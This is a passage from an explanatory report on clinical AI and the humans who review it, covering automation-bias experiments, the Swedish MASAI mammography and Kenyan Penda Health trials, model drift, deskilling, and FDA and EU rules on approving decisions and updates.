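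A hospital can therefore learn a good deal about *a* from Brodeur and Ferber, at least for written cases, but nothing about *c* or *w*.

### What happens when the AI is deliberately wrong

Researchers can measure *c* directly by planting errors and counting how many the clinicians correct. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right grade 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

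By these figures, the most experienced radiologists corrected 46% of the AI's errors and wrongly overruled about 18% of its correct suggestions, so their review would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 72% of the time. For the least experienced, the threshold would be about 50%. These thresholds are rough, because grading a mammogram is partly a matter of judgement and the experiment included only five very experienced readers. But the results suggest that a reviewer can both trust the AI too much and overrule it too readily.

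Explanations are often proposed as a way to help clinicians notice when an AI is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested them in a randomised study of 457 American clinicians, who read written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the fall without explanations. Clinicians mostly did not use the explanations to recognise that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image.

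The meta-analyses had different results for explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 update, they found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations, but this comparison was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The comparison also measures whether people did better than they would have alone. Explanations could improve that result by persuading people to accept more of the AI's answers, but the important question for supervision is whether people reject more of the wrong ones.

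Training physicians to use AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received correct advice on six written cases, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of them. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped.

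A hospital could also require clinicians to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Clinicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82%, those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The scores of the two groups that used the AI did not differ significantly from each other or from the 90% the AI scored alone. However, the researchers did not deliberately add errors to the AI's output, and a first opinion is supposed to help mainly when the AI is wrong.

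### Breast screening in Sweden

All of these experiments measured answers to prepared cases. The largest trial in real care is MASAI, which took place at four Swedish sites and tested whether AI could replace part of the work of reading mammograms. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every examination. In MASAI, an AI sorted the examinations by risk, sending low-risk ones to a single radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas on the images.

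The one decision the AI made alone in MASAI was whether an examination would get a second reader. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested reducing human review but did not test removing it.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Its main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

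| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

An earlier analysis found that the AI reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The trial strongly supports removing the second reader from low-risk examinations in a programme like Sweden's.

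The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, but it did not show that the method reduced them. The best estimate was a 12% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Some accounts overstate this result, including ecancer's statement that AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers by 12%.

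The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than in the control group, which was almost the same size. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so might have become apparent only after the two years, and finding them early could be a benefit. Others may never have caused harm. Finding more of those would also raise sensitivity, because it adds to the cancers found at screening without adding to the ones missed. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

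Gommers says the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read each image. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist improves or worsens the result. The researchers also note that they tested only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The last point matters because, in the experiment with planted errors, less experienced radiologists were much more easily misled.

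### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a *clinical officer*, a practitioner with three years of training. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green signal means no concerns, yellow means advice that the officer can choose to read, and red means a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The usual roles are reversed, since the AI reviews the clinician, but the clinician still decides whether to accept its advice and so has to judge its output much as any other supervisor would.

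Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had it with clinicians who didn't. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

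The physicians judged care from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. The study also used GPT-4.1 to rate the visits. By its ratings, treatment errors fell by 22%, compared with 13% by the physicians' ratings, which is another reason to be wary of using one AI to evaluate another.

During the study, the share of visits in which the AI group's first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. This is encouraging for people who worry that clinicians will come to depend on AI, because the clinicians seem to have learned from the warnings. However, they may have learned only what to write down.

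The later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, mainly measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

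The AI group had slightly more treatment failures but lower adjusted odds of failure. Patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, so the raw percentages are misleading if some clinics see sicker people. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another contributed 401 and 1,088. On the adjusted estimate, AI Consult would prevent about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, though the true effect could be zero.

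In the same trial, experts reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The tool would have looked successful on those ratings alone, but there was no clear improvement in prescribing or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, and officers with the tool identified slightly fewer people as being at risk of diabetes.

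How the officers handled warnings may explain part of the gap. Experts examined 1,000 red warnings and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Even if the other 716 included all 195 cases where the officers fully followed the advice, the officers ignored some or all of it in at least 521 of them. The main weakness of human review here was a high *w*, since the officers rejected a lot of good advice.

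They may have had practical reasons. While developing the tool, Penda found that warnings about gaps in a patient's history were often reasonable but would have required clinicians to change how they worked too much, so it made the tool more lenient. It also found that late advice was hard to use, because clinicians had often already told the patient what would happen next and felt awkward taking it back. A reviewer's *c* and *w* therefore depend partly on when and how the software presents its advice, and a hospital can change that timing and presentation without retraining anyone.

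Fourteen days may also be too short to detect some benefits. A clinician at Penda told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. A child like that might well have seemed fine two weeks later even without the tool, so the trial would have recorded no benefit. But we can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, or how often the tool leads to an unnecessary referral.

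Independent reviewers found that none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths in the trial resulted from the AI. This is reassuring about using the tool to advise clinicians, but it is little evidence that the tool would be safe acting alone, because the officers could have stopped the 42 pieces of bad advice from reaching patients. The trial's researchers acknowledge in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that it is also uncertain whether the results apply to richer countries. The AI may add less where care is already better.

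The trial tested one version of AI Consult, but Penda can replace GPT-4o with another model, and staff can edit the written instructions that shape much of the tool's behaviour. A better model might give better advice but also issue more warnings, and clinicians in Penda's early tests began to ignore warnings when there were too many. To know whether an update had helped, Penda would have to test the new model together with the clinicians who use it.

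## Observational studies of supervised AI in daily care

Hospitals may use an AI tool for years after its trial ends, while their patients, records software and staff habits change. Researchers mostly study these changes by reviewing routine records. This lets them cover far more patients than an experiment could, but without random assignment, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the AI.

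### A risk score for five million veterans

The Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health system for military veterans, calculates a Care Assessment Needs score each week for more than five million patients. The score ranks them by their chance of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. The agency uses it to plan extra care and to track whether high-risk patients receive palliative care. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the locked model to records from 2016 to 2020 and compared its predictions with patients' actual outcomes.

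| With the top 10% of patients flagged | Scores from December 2016 | Scores from December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who entered hospital or died within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of flags that were right | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| False flags for each correct one | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of hospitalisations and deaths flagged in advance | 48% | 48% |

In the final year, the model wrongly flagged about 18,300 more veterans than it would have at its 2016 error rate. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and they link the later decline to the pandemic, when veterans' use of hospitals, clinics and laboratory tests changed abruptly. The timing only partly fits this explanation, because about two-thirds of the decline had already appeared among patients scored in December 2019, whose 90 days ended in March 2020, just as the first American lockdowns began. A change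 in how the agency admitted patients or recorded admissions may have contributed.

Retraining the model would have fixed little of the problem, even though these figures look like a strong case for it. The score always flags the 10% of patients it ranks highest, so when fewer patients enter hospital or die, fewer of those flags can be right, however well the model ranks people. Even if the model had caught the same share of hospitalisations and deaths as in 2016, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 14.4%. The agency could have reduced false flags more simply by flagging fewer people.

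Retraining might have recovered a smaller loss. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of hospitalisations and deaths that the model flagged in advance fell from 50.2% to 48.0%. That would mean the model missed about 3,500 more veterans, though the change could be due to chance. Its risk predictions also became less accurate for the patients at highest risk.

Kolla and colleagues ran their analysis in 2023 and 2024, almost three years after the decline began. They don't report whether the agency noticed it sooner.

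### When the data arrive late

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four anonymised systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. All four became less accurate. A sepsis alert had an AUC of 0.80 before launch, 0.79 in its first six months and 0.75 after that.

The alert's calibration worsened sooner than its AUC, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC could have missed the problem for half a year. Kopanitsa measured calibration by the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones and lower when the predictions are too extreme. The slope fell from 0.99 before launch to 0.86 in the first six months and then to 0.69. At 0.69, two patients whose predicted odds of sepsis differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only about fivefold.

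Calibration worsened most when inputs such as recent vital signs, laboratory results and notes were missing or late. The decline had little to do with changes in patients' demographics. If late data caused it, repairing the data feed might help more than retraining the model. However, this association comes from a single organisation, and a successful alert can appear to lose accuracy because it prevents the outcomes it predicts.

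*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British screening sites. The images differed enough from earlier ones that the AI needed a modest update, so the team reset its threshold. Because this was a shadow deployment, the team found the problem before it could affect anyone.

It is hard to say how common drift is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set, but warns that the combinations came from several fields and that the figure is not a failure rate for pathology tools. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, most studies of drift have used research data sets rather than models in live use.

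### Colonoscopists in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others.

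The main comparison covers only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, the largest Norwegian test of the same question. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their results are not directly comparable with the Polish percentages.

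| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study's adjusted estimate was a 31% drop, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely in the Norwegian group. But researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be real but fade once the AI is gone.

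A change in patients may also explain the Polish result more simply. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. A change in patients would lower the figures both with and without AI, and doctors using AI did find adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than before it was introduced, though chance could explain that difference.

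Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, but the doctors in those trials often alternated between working with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that if alternating makes doctors' unaided work worse, the trials overestimate the benefit of AI.

Much of the fall in the Polish study came from five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway. In a later reply to letters, they call the study hypothesis-generating.

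Other evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results reassuring, though doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six endoscopists, reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later work.

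### Two conclusions from deskilling

People who want to remove the reviewer can argue that a doctor who has lost the skill to find adenomas unaided is unlikely to notice the ones the AI misses, so the hospital pays for a review that catches few errors. Others can use the same evidence to argue for keeping the reviewer and protecting the doctor's skill, because someone has to take over when the software fails or drifts.

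In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) think doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, such as viewing the whole bowel lining. They argue that this shift is harmful only if hospitals let the skills doctors need without AI disappear. To protect those skills, they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it.

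If the AI helps, patients receive worse care when doctors practise without it. At the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about three more examinations per 100 with the AI on, although that gap could be due to chance. Practising on simulated cases would avoid this harm to patients. Whether to remove the reviewer or protect the reviewer's skills therefore depends on how often the AI fails in ways a practised doctor would catch. The colonoscopy studies didn't measure this, because they counted what doctors found without AI rather than how many of the AI's mistakes they corrected.

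### Overrides and alert fatigue

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override an AI, but a low rate may mean either that the model is good or that reviewers are inattentive. Suppose clinicians at two hospitals each override two outputs in 100. At the first, the AI makes two errors and the clinicians catch both. At the second, it makes ten errors and they catch two, so eight reach patients. Each hospital could check for missed errors by asking independent experts to judge 100 approved cases without seeing the AI's answers. The experts should find about eight errors at the second hospital and none at the first.

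Overrides may not give much warning of drift either. Two of Kopanitsa's systems recorded whether clinicians acknowledged or overrode their alerts. These responses were only weakly related to the decline in calibration, and that relationship could be due to chance.

A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean the AI is wrong. Clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because treatment has already started, or reject sound advice, as the clinical officers in Kenya often did. Hospitals therefore need to record why clinicians override alerts, as well as how often.

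*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many unhelpful warnings. It can develop even when a model has a good AUC. If five in 100 patients develop sepsis, an alert that catches four of them but wrongly flags 15% of the others produces about 14 false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model had AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems, but few of its alerts were right and they placed a heavy burden on staff.

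The study recommends silencing some alerts. This could help staff concentrate on the rest, but no clinician reviews a silenced alert, so the hospital in effect lets the software determine which patients need no warning.

Staff may respond very differently to tools with the same purpose. Clinicians evaluated most of the alerts from TREWS, but staff at one health system did not acknowledge most alerts from Epic's tool. The difference could come from the alerts' accuracy, their design or the hospitals' routines.

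AI can also make a task take longer. The Norwegian doctors spent longer inspecting the bowel when the AI was on, although the recorded times excluded examinations in which they took samples or removed polyps. Some found its sound signal disturbing. But in the British mammography study, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% in a simulation. An AI is more likely to save time when it replaces a reader than when it gives the same reader more to check.

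### Monitoring with the staff available

Raz and colleagues describe how physicians in hospitals that adopted AI early act as the "AI's QA testers", working out where a system is reliable and where its factory settings produce too many alerts. Some vendors appoint "champions" among the staff to help adapt the tool. Checks after launch remain inconsistent. Revalidating a retrained system is expensive, so staff tend to use a system selectively to work around its weaknesses.

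*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to monitor models routinely, and that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to detect drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that a department track errors and results for different groups of patients, define in advance when to suspend the tool, and keep a plan for restoring the previous version. That is a lot of work for physicians who are testing the system between patients.

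Small hospitals also have too few cases to detect drift quickly. The share of correct flags from the veterans' score fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. To reliably detect a fall of that size, a hospital would need the outcomes of about 1,300 flagged patients before the fall and 1,300 after it. At about 235 alerts a month, the two San Diego emergency departments would take nearly six months to collect the later group.

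Pooling results would be faster, but it works best when hospitals use the same model. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had fixed coefficients, whereas *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 2 as locally trained. Local training may make the model suit each hospital's patients better, but each hospital then has its own model to check. Missing and late inputs are easier to monitor because staff can count them without waiting for patients' outcomes.

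### What a comparison group would add

The date determined whether the AI software was on at the Polish centres, which allowed a fair comparison of its immediate effect. The study had no such comparison for deskilling, which would have required data from similar centres that never introduced AI, to check whether detection also fell there in early 2022. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

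A comparison group doesn't help much if clinicians choose who goes into it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, but they chose when to use it. They may have used it more often for certain examinations, or the radiologists who used it most may have been better readers. The Swedish screening trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

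The drift studies compared a model's earlier and later accuracy, not the health of patients treated with and without an update, so they can't show how many people an update would have helped. None of these studies compared supervised AI with the same AI acting alone, so their records can't show how much harm the reviewers prevented or caused.

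## The rules on who must approve a decision or an update

American law splits the approval of decisions and updates between different authorities. The FDA decides which medical software a company may sell and which changes need a new application, while the states decide who may practise medicine. The European Union's AI Act covers both, but in separate articles.

### How the FDA came to approve updates in advance

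A company that changes a medical device on the American market must normally apply to the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it only has to keep a record. This suits a scanner that gets a new part every few years, but a company that retrained an AI model every month might need to submit twelve applications a year. It could avoid them all by locking the model so that it no longer changes.

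In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way round this in a discussion paper. A company would describe its future changes and its method for making them safely in the original application, and the FDA would review both once. The agency reported in its January 2021 action plan that one company had already used this approach for Caption Guidance, a product authorised in February 2020 that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

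On 29 December 2022, Congress enacted section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a company needs no new application for a change that follows a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for AI. The agency published a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and reissued the final version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement, in which the company makes the changes listed in its plan and applies again for any other significant change.

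### What a plan contains

A PCCP has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often the company expects to make it.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the scores a new version must reach.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

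The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable intensive-care patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving the software directly to patients |
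| Adviser on ventilator settings | Retraining at particular sites for patients with one condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | Catching more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. It must usually keep the same *indications for use*, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA may accept small exceptions to this second rule, such as naming an additional compatible device. The agency recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. A plan simply to keep improving the model would not qualify.

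These limits can delay an improvement. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the company retrains its alarm to raise sensitivity and finds that the new version can also predict instability in advance. Predicting instability might be more useful than the improvement the company planned, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company has to apply again before it can claim this ability.

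### One retraining, from new data to release

Suppose the intensive-care alarm catches 90% of episodes of instability. Its plan allows that rate to drop by up to three percentage points in a retrained version, as long as false alarms fall significantly.

The company collects new recordings as the plan describes and sets some aside where the engineers who retrain the model can't see them. It then retrains the model and tests it on the ones it set aside. If the new version catches 895 of 1,000 episodes, its sensitivity is 89.5%, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 87.5%, which is above the 87% minimum. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the company updates the labelling, tells users what has changed, records the results and releases the new version, without having to show the FDA the results first.

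With only 200 test episodes, a new version with the same sensitivity of 89.5% would fail. The confidence interval would extend down to about 85%, so the company would not have shown that the loss was within the margin. It would have to record the failure and withhold the new version, and hospitals would keep using the old one.

Only an "unresolvable" failure blocks an update, as Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change*. If the company finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a broken monitor that corrupted the test recordings, it can repeat the test. Collecting more cases until the model passes would be harder to justify. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will keep repeated testing from biasing the result.

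If the company wants a wider margin, it needs the FDA to authorise a revised plan. If it releases the failed version anyway, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

The guidance offers some protection against small losses that add up. A company should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. A rival that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to the alarm must compare it with the alarm as first authorised. A version updated under the plan can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

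The December 2024 guidance lists more than two dozen questions about data management, but none about feedback loops, in which a device alters the outcomes that its maker later uses to retrain it. As in the sepsis example, a company that retrained the intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms could teach it to ignore patients like those it had helped. The FDA can still ask about this when it reviews a plan.

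### Automatic changes and changes at one site

The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically. The plan must state which changes are automatic, and the agency suggests limiting how far they can go. It also encourages companies to discuss such plans with its reviewers before applying. So the law doesn't require a person to approve each update, but the FDA must first approve the process that produces them.

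A plan may also let copies of a device change differently at different hospitals. The company must explain which local conditions justify this, and the labelling should describe each site's version. The ventilator adviser in the table is an example.

The guidance gives no standard boundaries for automatic updates. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that relying on private discussions could lead the FDA to give companies inconsistent advice and could discourage some from seeking a plan. When the final guidance came out, MedTech Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. The FDA addressed the supervision of changing systems again in a discussion paper in August 2026.

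### An update to a lung scan reader

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update that IMVARIA made to Fibresolve under a PCCP. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. IMVARIA employees co-wrote the paper.

The original version used only the scan. The new one combines the original model with another that also uses age, sex and *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses only the original model.

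The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 patients with the disease, the new version identified 37 and the old one 34. Of the 217 without it, the new version correctly ruled it out in 191 and the old one in 188. These differences could be due to chance. The company only had to show that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by ten percentage points or more, and that both still met the minimums set for the original device.

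Ten points is a generous margin. The original version's sensitivity in this test was 41%, and the minimum was 30%. With enough test patients, a new version that found only 32% of cases could have passed.

The company trained the updated Fibresolve model on the same patients it had used to develop the first version, not on data from real-world use. It then tested the update on the patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation. This made the comparison between versions fair, but it couldn't show how the update performs on more recent patients.

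### How many devices have a plan

Few authorised AI devices have a PCCP, though researchers' counts differ. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found that 43 of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had PCCPs, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 of 168 for 2024 alone, and Innolitics counted 30 of 295 for 2025. Those two counts total 58, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the researchers must have counted differently or missed some plans.

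None of the three counts separates plans for learning from use from plans for other changes, such as support for a new scanner. The public record may be too incomplete to separate them. Dabek and colleagues found that about 10% of the plans had no public list of planned changes, and that only 72% reported all four elements they looked for. Even if every plan involved learning from use, the great majority of newly authorised devices would still have no advance permission for significant changes.

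Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be that a plan requires work before anyone knows whether the update will succeed. Ropes & Gray doubts that a plan will always get changes to patients faster. Companies also can't add a first plan through the *special 510(k)*, a shortened application for certain changes to their own devices.

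### When a clinician's review keeps software outside FDA rules

The FDA doesn't require a clinician to review every output of an authorised device. A company can seek authorisation for a system that acts alone, but must show that the system is safe and effective when used that way. Clinician review matters more for software that companies want to sell without authorisation.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

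- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition concerns what the software makes possible, so the software doesn't become a device if a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. The condition is therefore a weak safeguard against automation bias. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model still misled clinicians who could see what had influenced it. That model analysed X-rays, so it would have counted as a device, but the same problem could affect software that summarises the reasons for its recommendations in text.

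In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now uses enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense when a list would have to include bad options. But the software has to determine that only one option is appropriate, and a clinician who sees no alternatives may be less likely to question it.

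The revision did not change the 2016 law, and the FDA could withdraw its enforcement discretion without a vote in Congress. The agency also uses enforcement discretion in a pilot programme called TEMPO.

The FDA's rules on updates also don't apply to software that isn't a device. Its maker could retrain it every night without a PCCP, as long as it still met the four conditions. Clinicians' ability to check each recommendation therefore replaces outside review of updates. It is a poor substitute if an update introduces an error that looks plausible, because clinicians may not know that the software has changed.

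### Licences to practise medicine

FDA authorisation allows a company to sell a product, but it doesn't license the product to practise medicine. State laws reserve diagnosis and treatment for licensed people, and an AI can't hold a licence. Federal law also allows only licensed practitioners to prescribe prescription drugs. The FDA could therefore authorise an AI to recommend a dose, but a clinician would still have to sign the prescription.

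The line between performing a test and practising medicine is less clear. When an autonomous system checks a photograph of the eye for diabetic disease, a clinic can treat the result as a test and leave the treatment to a doctor, but an AI that questions a patient, diagnoses them and prescribes a drug is doing what a doctor does.

Some states have passed laws specific to AI. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and a licensed therapist there must review and approve any therapeutic decision an AI makes. In California, a licensed professional, not AI alone, must make a health insurer's decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Neither law requires anyone to approve updates to the AI.

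States can also loosen these limits, for example by waiving their own rules for a pilot. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the product.

### The European Union

The AI Act classes much clinical AI as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. How much oversight is necessary depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

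Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. It does require two people to confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The legislators could have written a similar rule for medicine, but they didn't. A human on the loop could satisfy the article if they had the time and information to intervene. The article doesn't rule out a system such as ChestLink, which reports healthy X-rays by itself.

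Hospitals have a matching duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). In an EU study cited in that paper, only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act's obligations.

European privacy law may come closer to requiring a human in the loop. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone if those decisions significantly affect them. There are exceptions, including one for explicit consent, but the rules are stricter for health data. A decision to refuse someone treatment would probably count as significant, but it is less clear whether every diagnosis would.

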